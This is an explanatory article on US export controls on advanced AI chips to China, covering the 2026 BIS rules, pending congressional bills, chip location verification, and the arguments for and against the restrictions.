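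President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could also sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the terms on 15 January 2026 in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The rule moves chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. BIS gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the limit.

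The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule appeared. The exporter also has to certify that:

- American customers won't wait longer for their orders, and chip factories won't divert capacity from products for them.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau won't exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States.
- The Chinese buyer will screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.
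- An independent American laboratory will test a sample from each shipment, in the United States, to confirm the chips' performance.

The application must also list any remote users who are based in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose parent companies are. Licence applications for Chinese companies' data centres outside China still face a presumption of denial, so a Chinese company could get approval for H200s more easily in Shanghai than in Kuala Lumpur. Shipments to China from a third country face the same presumption.

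The requirement to export the chips from the United States is also meant to raise money. The administration wanted a quarter of the proceeds, but the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The administration therefore charges a 25% import tariff when the chips enter the United States from Taiwan on their way to China. Lawfare notes that critics have questioned whether this is legal.

A licence policy doesn't guarantee sales. Nvidia said in November 2026 that it had stopped selling the H200 to China.

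### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

The older rules mostly governed who received a chip. A Chinese developer that couldn't import an H100 could rent time on one in Malaysia, and many exporters believed this was lawful. The Bureau of Industry and Security responded with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which became available for public inspection on 16 November. The document refers to "SI", for "Super Intelligence", which an executive order has substituted for "AI".

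ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reported that the rule took effect immediately. The rule's text makes it effective on publication in the Federal Register, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that it was published on 19 November. As an interim final rule, it applies now, though the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

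Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any overseas data centre that they know will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS will judge applications case by case. An H100 or H200 has a TPP of 15,824, so the limit equals about 758 of these chips.

Suppose a data centre in Malaysia owns 2,000 H100s. If it rents 500 to a Chinese company, the total is 7.9 million TPP and the new control doesn't apply. If it rents the company 800, the total is 12.7 million and the control applies. The operator can't avoid the limit by dividing the chips between two sites that work as a single system. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds that the rule is unclear on whether to combine the totals if two unrelated Chinese companies rent 400 chips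 each.

The limit is low by the standards of frontier training. At 50% utilisation, the rate the European Commission assumes, 758 H100s would take more than eight years to perform 10^26 operations. They could still run existing models for many users or train much smaller ones.

BIS treats a change of customer as a new transfer of the chips, even if nobody moves them. A data centre that bought its chips lawfully may therefore need a licence before it takes on a large Chinese client. Data centres that already had such clients must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". Applying by then isn't enough. Computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, is exempt.

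Suppliers must also find out how a data centre checks its customers. If the data centre can't or won't explain, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless it resolves the doubt. BIS extends the control to a data centre whose non-Chinese customer trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one, so a supplier may need information about its customers' customers.

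The rule separately requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS considers these countries to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, which means the delivery of chips to unauthorised users or countries. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt from this requirement if the exporter files regular reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence unless only preapproved organisations are involved.

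Chip factories and packagers also have fewer ways to show that a chip is exempt. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for chip designers in Israel, because they can't qualify as "authorized" under the new terms and need individual approval. The rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule but keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

The October 2023 rules required a licence for chips sent abroad "for an entity" with Chinese headquarters. BIS now maintains that this always included chips in a foreign data centre if a Chinese company was the only remote user or used more than half of the computing power, which could create trouble over past deals. It advises exporters who broke the rule to report themselves. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks this as a prohibition that nobody had noticed for three years, and Morrison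 Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deals contestable. A court might ask how exporters could have known about an interpretation that BIS had not clearly stated.

### The chip bills in Congress

BIS can write these rules in a week and withdraw them just as quickly. The bills now in Congress would put some limits into statute, so loosening them would take another vote.

Bloomberg's Eastland reported on 4 December 2026 that House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach three of these bills to the annual defence bill: the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. Senator Tim Scott, the last person whose approval they needed, had consented the day before. The final text was not yet public, and the defence bill still needed to pass both houses and get the president's signature. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century, so the chip provisions have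 a good chance. But in 2025 Nvidia and the White House got another chip measure removed, the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority in buying advanced chips.

#### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Representative Brian Mast introduced this bill in December 2025 as the administration prepared to license the H200. According to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025), the bill would give Congress the kind of oversight it has over arms sales. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Mast, 2026), a later version that Mast offered as an addition to the House defence bill in June 2026, sets out how it would work.

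That version has two classes of chip. "Covered" chips include everything in the October 2023 tiers, plus any chip with memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes a second or more, which would include the H20. Before licensing one for a Chinese company, BIS would have to send Congress the application and certify that the sale would not support China's military or harm American security. Congress would then have 30 days to pass a joint resolution against the sale. The president could veto that resolution, so Congress would usually need two-thirds of both houses to stop a sale he wanted, and the review would more reliably delay and publicize sales than block them.

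BIS would have to refuse every licence for "restricted" chips, defined as those with a TPP of at least 21,000, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 21. The H200 meets neither test. Nvidia's next-generation Blackwell B200 meets the first, with a TPP of about 36,000. For any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026, the limit falls to the old 4,800 or less, so Nvidia couldn't design a new chip for China just below the H200's level, as it did with the A800 and H20.

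The June text would also have cancelled existing licences and required BIS to refuse new ones until two weeks after Commerce gave Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. It set no deadline for that strategy, so a delay at Commerce could have prolonged the freeze. But trusted American companies could have moved covered chips to their own data centres in most countries without a licence.

Accounts differ on how long the December version would block sales of Blackwell-class chips. Eastland writes that it would block them for at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban. Both report that it would also restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Readers would need the final text to confirm the length of the ban.

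#### The MATCH and Chip Security Acts

The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking machines. American officials would first negotiate with allies, chiefly the Netherlands and Japan, to bring their controls into line with American ones. The administration would then have to apply American controls directly to the allies' machines. An earlier version would have stopped companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China, which soon become less productive without spare parts and expert maintenance. Under the softened version, the companies would need American permission to service them.

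Under the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department would have to require a safeguard against the diversion of exported advanced chips to countries such as China. The safeguard could either track where each chip is or monitor inventory. A tracking system could provide regular evidence from the chip itself, whereas an inventory check could be little more than a count of what the customer says it has.

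#### The Remote Access Security Act

This bill from Representative Michael Lawler has passed the House. It would give BIS explicit authority to control a foreign company's use of a chip over a network, but BIS would still have to write the rules. The bill could cover a Chinese company that rents computing power inside the United States. The November rule does little to restrict such a company because it applies only when a chip is exported or transferred.

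Eastland doesn't list Lawler's proposal among the measures in the defence bill. The remote-access provisions of the AI OVERWATCH Act may have some of the same effects, but it is unconfirmed whether any of Lawler's text is included. Lau and colleagues say another proposal, the BLADE Act, was circulating in November, and Eastland doesn't list that either.

### How location verification works

A chip's own report of its location is unreliable because a smuggler could falsify it. Satellite receivers are also unreliable, because data centres block the signal and cheap equipment can imitate it. The most promising method relies on the speed of light.

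The manufacturer puts a secret digital key in each chip. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with the key and returns it. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay limits how far away it can be:

$$d \leq \frac{c \times t}{2}$$

Here *d* is the distance, *t* is the time for the round trip and *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a chip's reply in four milliseconds, the chip is within 600 kilometres, so it can't be in China. Someone trying to cheat can delay the reply but can't make it arrive sooner. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and rarely take a straight path, so the chip is normally much closer than this maximum distance.

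Estimating a chip's location from its response time is imprecise. A 20-millisecond response shows only that the chip is within 3,000 kilometres of the server, because the delay could come from distance or a congested network. Officials would need servers near the data centres they wanted to check, and near China's land borders even those might not be enough to show which side a chip is on.

If a chip doesn't respond, the test can't show whether it is in China, in a warehouse or broken. A missing response is still a reason to inspect, particularly if 500 chips from one shipment stop responding in the same week. The test is also unreliable if someone has extracted a chip's secret key, because that person could respond from Malaysia on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen. Chips sold without a suitable key or software may be impossible to check this way.

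Nvidia belongs to an industry group that had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November 2026, with the Chip Security Act close to passage, the company announced that it would require overseas "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software. The software can track processors' locations for US government audits. The announcement weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, but the software will mainly help with chips whose owners cooperate, because smugglers have a strong incentive to remove it or keep the machine off the internet.

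A location check, however accurate, can't identify who is using a chip. A company in Shanghai can rent a processor that stays in Malaysia, and the processor will pass every check. To detect this, BIS has to rely on the customer records that data centres keep under the November rule, and on its ability to find out who owns those customers.

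## The case for restricting chip exports

Supporters of chip controls argue in five steps. Advanced AI needs a great deal of computing power. A few companies in the United States and allied countries control the supply of the chips that provide it. If governments stop those companies from selling chips to China, China will have less computing power in total. It will then have weaker AI or use AI less widely. That would be a good thing. The last step is a political judgement, while the first four are technical or economic claims that evidence could prove wrong.

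Eastland reports that before Huang testified on 3 December 2026, Senator Warren summed up the three chip bills as sending China neither chips nor the machines for making them, and tagging every chip that leaves the country. Supporters give several reasons for this policy.

### Why AI needs so many chips

Developers use chips to train models, to run the experiments that lead to better models, and to answer users. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei uses invented figures to illustrate how training costs rise with ability: a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. He expected that building AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027.

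AI companies also need chips for research. The Chinese developer DeepSeek put the cost of training its V3 model at about $6 million, but Amodei cites unconfirmed reports that the company had 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, worth around $1 billion. Companies use the extra chips to develop the ideas behind a model, and sometimes to train larger models that aren't ready to release.

The computing power used to run AI models for users matters for a country's economy and army. A country with few chips might train an excellent model but be unable to run it for every factory and government office that wanted it.

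A good reason to single out chips is that China already has the engineers, the data and plenty of cheap electricity, and customs officers can intercept processors but can't stop ideas from spreading. This is why Chhabra stressed that access to chips was "controllable". Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, makes a weaker argument when it calls talent, data and better algorithms "irrelevant if the compute is insufficient". Much the same could be said of any essential ingredient, since chips are useless without engineers.

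### The supply-chain chokepoints

A chokepoint is a stage of production with so few suppliers that one or two governments can cut off a customer. Advanced AI chips have several:

- **Design.** Nvidia and AMD design the leading chips for sale. Google and Amazon design others, mainly for their own data centres.
- **Manufacture.** TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them, and Samsung in South Korea is one of its few rivals.
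- **Memory.** Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory.
- **Machines.** Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells scanners that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, whose very short wavelength can draw the finest patterns.

To match Nvidia without foreign help, China would have to replace all of these suppliers. Its chipmakers have older scanners that use deep ultraviolet light, which has a longer wavelength. A factory can print finer patterns with these machines by exposing the same layer several times, but this is slower and ruins more chips. Supporters therefore also want to restrict the older scanners and their maintenance, which is the purpose of the MATCH Act.

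Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's product plans projecting that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If that is right, a tenth of Nvidia's 2026 output would give China two and a half times as much computing power as Huawei's entire output that year. Supporters of export controls therefore don't accept that Chinese factories would quickly make up for blocked sales.

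These are projections, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in them because it competes with Chinese developers. Huawei's share could drop to 2% in 2027 even if it made more chips than in 2026, as long as Nvidia's production grew fast enough.

### From refused sales to weaker AI

Refusing to sell chips to China lowers its total computing power only if Chinese companies can't get as much some other way. Amodei accepted in January 2025 that DeepSeek had probably obtained some smuggled chips, but he thought smuggling was limited in scale. He argued that traders can hide $1 billion of business but would struggle to hide $10 billion, and that a million chips may be physically hard to smuggle.

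The think tank CNAS (2025) wrote that smuggling was already eroding the American lead. Anthropic also points to chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Supporters of export controls see both as reasons for stricter enforcement. That makes sense if smuggled and rented chips amount to much less than China would buy in an open market, which only evidence on the quantities can show.

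The next step in the argument is that less computing power leads to weaker AI, and the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has estimated the size of this effect. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (3 December 2026) reports IFP's finding that the top American developers have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how AI ability has risen with computing power in the past, IFP thinks this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months.

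Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of the advantage is worth about three and a quarter months:

$$\text{lead in months} \approx 3.25 \times \log_2 R$$

Here *R* is the ratio of American to Chinese computing power. If chip sales halved the ratio from 16 to 8, the lead would shrink from 13 months to just under ten. A tenfold advantage gives a lead of about 11 months by this formula, but Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates it with one to two years. So the conversion is rough, but in both versions, an advantage in computing power is worth months or years of progress.

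The measured gap is only about half of IFP's 13 months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that China's best models now score about as well as American ones did six and a half months ago. IFP thinks Chinese developers have closed about half of the lead by distilling American models, which is why supporters of chip controls usually also want action against unauthorised distillation. But ChinaTalk calls the evidence behind the estimate scarce, and the gap could also be six months because computing power matters less than IFP assumes. The performance of Chinese models under the controls is a better test of this step of the argument than the formula.

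### Why efficient Chinese models might strengthen the case

DeepSeek's cheap models persuaded many people in January 2025 that chips mattered less than they had thought. Amodei drew the opposite conclusion.

He calls an improvement in efficiency a "compute multiplier". With a multiplier of two, a company can train the $10 million model for $5 million. In practice, he says, companies spend as much as before, or more, and get a better model.

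On his invented scale, a fourfold gain in efficiency adds about 12 percentage points at any budget. A Chinese developer with $10 million goes from 40% to 52%, and an American one with $100 million goes from 60% to 72%, so the gap between them stays at 20 points. The gain also means that a shipment of 100,000 chips can do the work that 400,000 did before, so a government that blocks its sale withholds four times as much computing work.

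The argument assumes that both sides get the improvement. If only the Chinese developer had it, the scores would be 52% and 60%, and the gap would shrink to eight points. Amodei expected American companies to adopt any of DeepSeek's methods that they hadn't already found. ChinaTalk sees little reason for developers with few chips to discover improvements faster, since they can run fewer experiments. A chip shortage may still lead them to focus on efficiency. In House testimony in April 2026, Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher, said that Chinese companies had turned to algorithmic and engineering solutions because they had less computing power than their American rivals.

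Amodei also denied that DeepSeek's low costs were exceptional. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. He also judged V3 to be worse than American models from a year earlier, by a gap worth roughly a factor of two in training cost. If DeepSeek was just keeping up with the trend, V3 should therefore have cost about an eighth as much as those models. But a paper his team published in 2020 put the gain from better algorithms at 1.68 times a year, and at that rate V3 should have cost about 30% as much. Amodei thought progress had sped up since then, and his fourfold figure also includes better hardware.

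Gains in training efficiency support the argument that chip controls keep the United States ahead more than the argument that they keep a particular ability from China. If the computing power needed to train a given model falls by three-quarters each year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today will take about 6,000 in two years. Controls could then preserve the American lead while China still acquired, somewhat later, every ability that worried Congress.

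### Why supporters want China to have less

The political argument for restricting chip exports rests on a view of the Chinese government as authoritarian. Anthropic argues that authoritarian rulers have always needed many people to watch and punish the rest, and that powerful AI could remove this limit on repression. In his 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that the aim was to keep authoritarian governments from achieving military dominance, and that he didn't want to deny China the benefits of AI for science and medicine.

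Supporters of chip export controls often fail to distinguish three goals: denying China's military the use of American chips, keeping a national lead, and gaining time to make AI safe or negotiate limits on it. A policy can meet one of these goals and fail at another, so people who accept the case for controls still have to decide what the controls should achieve.

#### Denying military use

Amodei was thinking of national security when he compared the planned H200 sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", in an interview quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). Anthropic's policy paper says that China's army is buying commercial AI systems and has used DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

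This goal has led members of Congress to ask who the customers are. On 19 November 2026 Representative Mast released records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May. Lau and colleagues report that 150,000 of these were for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, together about a quarter of the total, and that the Pentagon now classes both buyers as Chinese military companies. By May, Nvidia and AMD had not shipped any of the approved chips.

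By this standard, the controls have worked if China's armed forces and their suppliers lack abilities that American chips would have given them. China's total stock of chips is a poor measure of this, because running an existing model for a few hundred drones may take very little computing power. The tools best suited to this aim are lists of forbidden customers, checks on resale, and tracking of chips' locations. These are enough only if the armed forces depend on their own chips. If the armed forces can buy a finished model from a civilian company, officials have to restrict that company's chips too, and a narrow military control begins to resemble a general ban.

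#### Keeping a national lead

For people who want the United States to lead China in AI, it hardly matters who in China buys the chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China got ahead in AI, "nothing else would matter", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. Warren's summary of the bills includes no exception for civilian customers. Senator Banks's GAIN AI Act also pursued a lead, but by putting American buyers first.

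In his 2025 essay, Amodei explains why some supporters think even a short lead could be decisive. If China obtained millions of chips, both it and the United States would have extremely capable AI, and he thought China might put more of its talent and money into military uses. If China did not get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such AI for a time. They could use their models to build better ones, which might make their lead last.

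The obvious measure of success is the gap in months between the best American and Chinese models. Anthropic wants an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, and cites a study estimating that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times the computing power of China's AI sector. IFP's conversion equates an elevenfold advantage with a lead of about 11 months, and a 24-month lead would require an advantage of roughly 170 times. Anthropic's upper figure must therefore depend on more than chips, such as AI that speeds up its own development or measures to stop distillation.

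A country can also lead on tests of AI models and still trail in their use. Anthropic concedes that China could make up for weaker models by putting them to work faster at home and selling them cheaply abroad. Supporters with this goal need broad controls on chips for any Chinese buyer, rented computing power, memory and chipmaking machines, and must keep tightening those controls as technology improves.

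#### Gaining time

Amodei (2026) gives the lead a different purpose in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his September essay calling for slower development. He wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used it to make their models safer. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, he still wanted democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible" and not to sell China advanced chips. Kumari (2026) explains in *AI slow down* that Amodei accepts that the American lead limits how far democratic countries can slow down on their own.

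IFP's figures suggest that slowing down might reduce the American lead fairly little. If American developers gave up half their computing power, the ratio would fall from 16 to 8 and they would lose about three months of their 13-month lead. ChinaTalk makes the same general point, that a large cut in computing power shrinks a lead less than people expect.

For safety, the length of the lead matters less than how developers use it. If American companies used a two-year lead to race each other, it would satisfy Bessent but do nothing for safety. Chip controls therefore need to be paired with domestic rules, such as the testing rules and speed limits that *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes for federal law.

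The extra time could also allow for an agreement with China. The September essay sets out four levels of cooperation, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, and the November sequel proposes pursuing coordination "while also holding the line on export controls". Anthropic expects talks to go best when the American advantage is large.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't sign an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. They think the United States should therefore be ready to use the threat of "throttling" to encourage a mutual agreement, and to give up the throttling in exchange for pacing. Chip controls could be part of such a bargain only if the president could both tighten and lift them. Limits written into statute, like those in the AI OVERWATCH Act, would be harder to trade away. A successful deal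 would limit AI development in a way both countries could verify, and the United States might have to sell China more chips in return.

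## The case against restricting chip exports

China's government opposes all American chip controls and challenged them at the World Trade Organization in December 2022. Most American critics want narrower controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the policy "a failure" in May 2025, but in his December 2026 Senate testimony, quoted by KIOS, he said export compliance was "essential to protecting national security". The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, wants officials to keep controls "to a minimum" (*Decoupling Risks*, 2025). The technology analyst Ben Thompson would let China buy chips but tighten the controls on the machines that make them (*AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, 2025).

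Some arguments against restricting chip exports also support restricting exports of chipmaking equipment. Someone who mainly fears a strong Chinese chip industry could consistently favor selling China processors but not the lithography scanners used to make them.

### Keeping Chinese developers on American technology

Nvidia's chips run CUDA, a software platform on which programmers have built AI tools for almost twenty years. A developer that moves to Huawei's chips has to adapt its code and work with less mature tools. Critics of the controls expect most Chinese developers to stay with Nvidia for as long as they can buy its chips. If the United States bans the sales, Huawei gains customers, money for research, and thousands of programmers who find and fix the faults in its software. Huawei can then sell the improved product in other countries.

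Huang told investors in May 2025 that "shielding Chinese chipmakers from U.S. competition only strengthens them abroad". He had an obvious commercial interest, and on the same call he valued the Chinese market at $50 billion. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended renewed H20 sales that July by saying he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack". Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats have since begun investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family influenced his decisions. David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, backed the H200 sales partly because he expected them to take business from Huawei.

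Some evidence suggests that American restrictions help Chinese suppliers. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, compared Chinese companies on the BIS restriction lists with similar unlisted companies. The listed companies lost American suppliers and formed more new relationships with Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers didn't change significantly. However, a count of suppliers doesn't show whether the replacements were as good.

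The best reply is that selling chips to China can keep it dependent on American technology only if the Chinese government allows it. That government set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the main chip controls. In the summer of 2025, soon after the United States allowed H20 sales again, Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip. Sacks himself said in December 2025, within days of the H200 decision, that China was "rejecting our chips" because it wanted independence in semiconductors.

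If Huawei can already sell every chip its factories can make, a ban on Nvidia's chips gives it higher prices and more secure orders but few additional sales in the short run. The argument then depends on how fast Chinese factories can expand, so Thompson's combination of selling chips and withholding chipmaking machines is more coherent than selling more of both.

Making China dependent on American chips gives the United States leverage only if a president might one day cut off the supply. Chinese buyers know this could happen because they lost access to the H20 in April 2025. The more openly American officials describe sales as a way to create addiction, the more reason the Chinese government has to pay for inferior domestic substitutes.

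### Lost sales and research

American chip companies fund research from their sales, so critics say that closing a large market will eventually weaken the industry the controls are supposed to keep ahead. Crosignani and colleagues give the most careful evidence of the cost to companies.

One study matched the names of 732 Chinese organisations on three BIS lists with a database of business relationships. It found 250 cases between 2010 and 2022 in which BIS listed a customer of an American supplier. In the 20 days after a listing, the supplier's shares fell about 2.5% more than movements in the wider market would predict. The 156 suppliers lost an average of $857 million each in market value, or about $130 billion in total.

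Crosignani and colleagues then compared the suppliers' accounts over the three years before and after a listing with those of other exporters to China of similar size in the same industry. The affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6%, their employment by 6.6%, and their operating profit by about a quarter of its average level. They didn't make up for the loss by finding new customers at home or in allied countries. They also dropped Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, perhaps because they feared those customers would resell the goods or be listed next. A later paper by Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli found that American mutual funds with more money in affected suppliers had more volatile returns and performed worse.

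These are substantial costs, but the study did not measure research spending, so it doesn't show that companies did less research. It did measure investment in buildings and equipment, which did not fall significantly. Most of the period it covers came before the October 2022 chip rules. The listings also named particular customers across electronics, telecommunications and machinery, so the percentages can't be applied directly to a ban on AI chips.

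ITIF estimates the effect on research with a model. It supposes that American companies lose all their semiconductor sales to China, which it puts at $76.7 billion in 2024, and that they keep spending 17.7% of revenue on research:

$$\$76.7\text{ billion} \times 0.177 \approx \$13.6\text{ billion}$$

ITIF estimates that full separation from China would cut the industry's research budget by about a quarter. But it presents this as a hypothetical case, and the lost sales would include memory, car sensors and other chips that current rules mostly don't restrict. In its mildest scenario, companies lose 10% of their Chinese revenue and cut research by about $1.4 billion.

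ITIF's figures also give little support to the warning about Huawei. Of the $76.7 billion in lost sales, Chinese companies would gain only about $9 billion and South Korean companies about $21 billion. But the model allocates the lost sales according to each country's existing market share, so it can't account for the Chinese government steering buyers towards domestic chips.

It is a poor assumption that research spending is a fixed share of revenue for Nvidia, the company at the centre of the dispute. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion and operating expenses, which include research, of $9.2 billion. Those expenses had grown by 57% in a year but had fallen from 10% of revenue to about 8%. Nvidia also returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, three times its operating expenses. According to Eastland, Nvidia's sales of less advanced chips to China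 in that quarter came to $2.4 billion, about 2% of its revenue.

Nvidia also can't make enough chips for its other customers. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, said on the November earnings call that demand still exceeded supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). The company had committed $390 billion to buying components and manufacturing capacity. It forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the next quarter while assuming no revenue from AI processors for Chinese data centres, as Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports. During a shortage, most of the chips that Nvidia doesn't sell to China have another buyer. This might change if the AI boom ended. Older chips such as the H200 also don't use exactly the same production lines as the newest ones.

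The losses mattered more in 2025. China had provided about $17 billion of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025, or 13%. When the government stopped H20 sales there that April, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge and said it would lose about $8 billion of sales in the following quarter. Its revenue that quarter was $46.7 billion. Much of the damage came from the sudden change, which left Nvidia with stock it couldn't easily sell elsewhere. This is a better argument for rules that companies can plan around than for lifting the controls.

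The revenue argument is more persuasive for toolmakers, which sell to a small number of chip factories. Eastland reports that ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026. In 2024 the share was more than a third, partly because Chinese factories were buying ahead of further restrictions. American toolmakers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research have also made a large share of their sales in China. New factories elsewhere can replace some of these orders, but a company that sells a few hundred large machines a year has fewer customers to choose from than Nvidia.

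### Strain on allies

Critics also worry that foreign customers will avoid American technology if Washington keeps restricting its use. Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, cites satellites as a warning in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) and wants Congress to leave the chip bills out of the annual defence bill.

In 1998, Congress put commercial satellites under military export rules after American companies had shared technical information with Chinese rocket makers. European manufacturers responded by advertising satellites without American parts, which they called "ITAR-free" after the rules. American companies lost market share, and about fourteen years later Congress allowed the rules to be relaxed.

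The comparison with satellites has limits. European companies could already build competitive satellites in 1998, while nobody yet offers a full substitute for Nvidia's best chips and software. The satellite rules also covered sales to close allies, whereas the current chip bills mainly target China.

The AI Diffusion Rule was much more like the satellite example because it would have capped chip imports by 17 of the 27 EU members. Two European commissioners objected in January 2025 that Europe was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". South Korea had a different complaint that August, when BIS cancelled standing permissions that had let Samsung and SK Hynix ship American tools to their own factories in China. BIS later replaced them with yearly approvals.

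The Dutch chipmaker Nexperia shows how US export controls can hurt an ally. The company makes simple chips for cars, and its Chinese owner was on the US Entity List. On 29 September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of listed companies, and the next day the Dutch government took control of important decisions at Nexperia. China then blocked exports of chips that Nexperia had packaged there, and Honda had to cut production in North America. The Dutch government said it had acted because of mismanagement, but court papers showed that American officials had pressed for a change of chief executive.

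Supporters of controls reply that allied governments have their own reasons to restrict China, and that acting alone is worse than acting with them. Crosignani and colleagues offer some support for this. They found that suppliers outside the United States, especially in allied countries, earned more after BIS listed their Chinese customers, and they cite the Dutch company ASML's sales to China as an example. A critic could conclude that Washington should stop restricting exports, while a supporter could conclude that it should bring the Dutch in sooner, which is the approach the MATCH Act takes.

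### Retaliation and the rare-earth dispute

China can retaliate against American companies in several ways. In 2023 it banned products made by Micron, the American memory company, from its critical infrastructure, and ITIF notes that Micron now intends to stop supplying server chips to China. In December 2024, one day after BIS issued new chip controls, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers need for electronics and weapons.

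China had stronger leverage with rare earths, metals used in the powerful magnets inside electric motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. It refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets that contain them. Shipments slowed, and Ford closed a Chicago car factory for a week in May because it had too few magnets.

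China introduced the April licences mainly in response to tariffs, so they are weak evidence about chip controls. The second round was more closely connected to those controls. On 9 October, ten days after BIS issued its ownership rule, China announced licence requirements for five more metals. It also claimed authority over foreign goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value, much as the United States claims authority over chips made in Taiwan. It would individually review licence applications involving the most advanced chips. China's commerce ministry justified the measures partly by pointing to the new American restrictions.

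Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff, and on 30 October he met Xi Jinping in South Korea. China agreed to suspend the October measures for a year, and the United States suspended the ownership rule for the same period.

This is the clearest case of retaliation that changed American export policy. Supporters of controls can fairly answer that China had restricted rare earths before, including in a 2010 dispute with Japan over a fishing boat, and would do so in other disputes even if Nvidia could sell freely. They would rather pay for mines and refineries outside China. But those take years to build, and until they are running, each new chip control carries a risk for car factories and arms makers that have nothing to do with AI.

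### Controls and an agreement on AI safety

Some critics oppose the controls because they worry about AI itself. In *There Can Be No Winners in a US-China AI Arms Race* (2025), Alvin Wang Graylin and Paul Triolo argue that hostile competition makes a disaster more likely for both countries, and that the two should work together on safety. They see the chip controls as part of that competition. Graylin is a technology executive and Triolo advises companies that do business in China, so they also have commercial reasons to want better relations.

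The argument depends partly on trust. A government that thinks its rival wants to hold it back permanently has little reason to reveal what its models can do or to slow down when asked. Its developers may also cut safety work to catch up.

Export controls that push chip production into China could also make a later agreement to limit AI development harder to check, unless controls on chipmaking machines keep Chinese factories small. Such an agreement would probably require the United States and China to count each other's chips. If most of China's chips came from Nvidia, inspectors could start from the company's sales records and use chips that can report their location. They would find it much harder to count chips made in Chinese factories that no outsider can enter.

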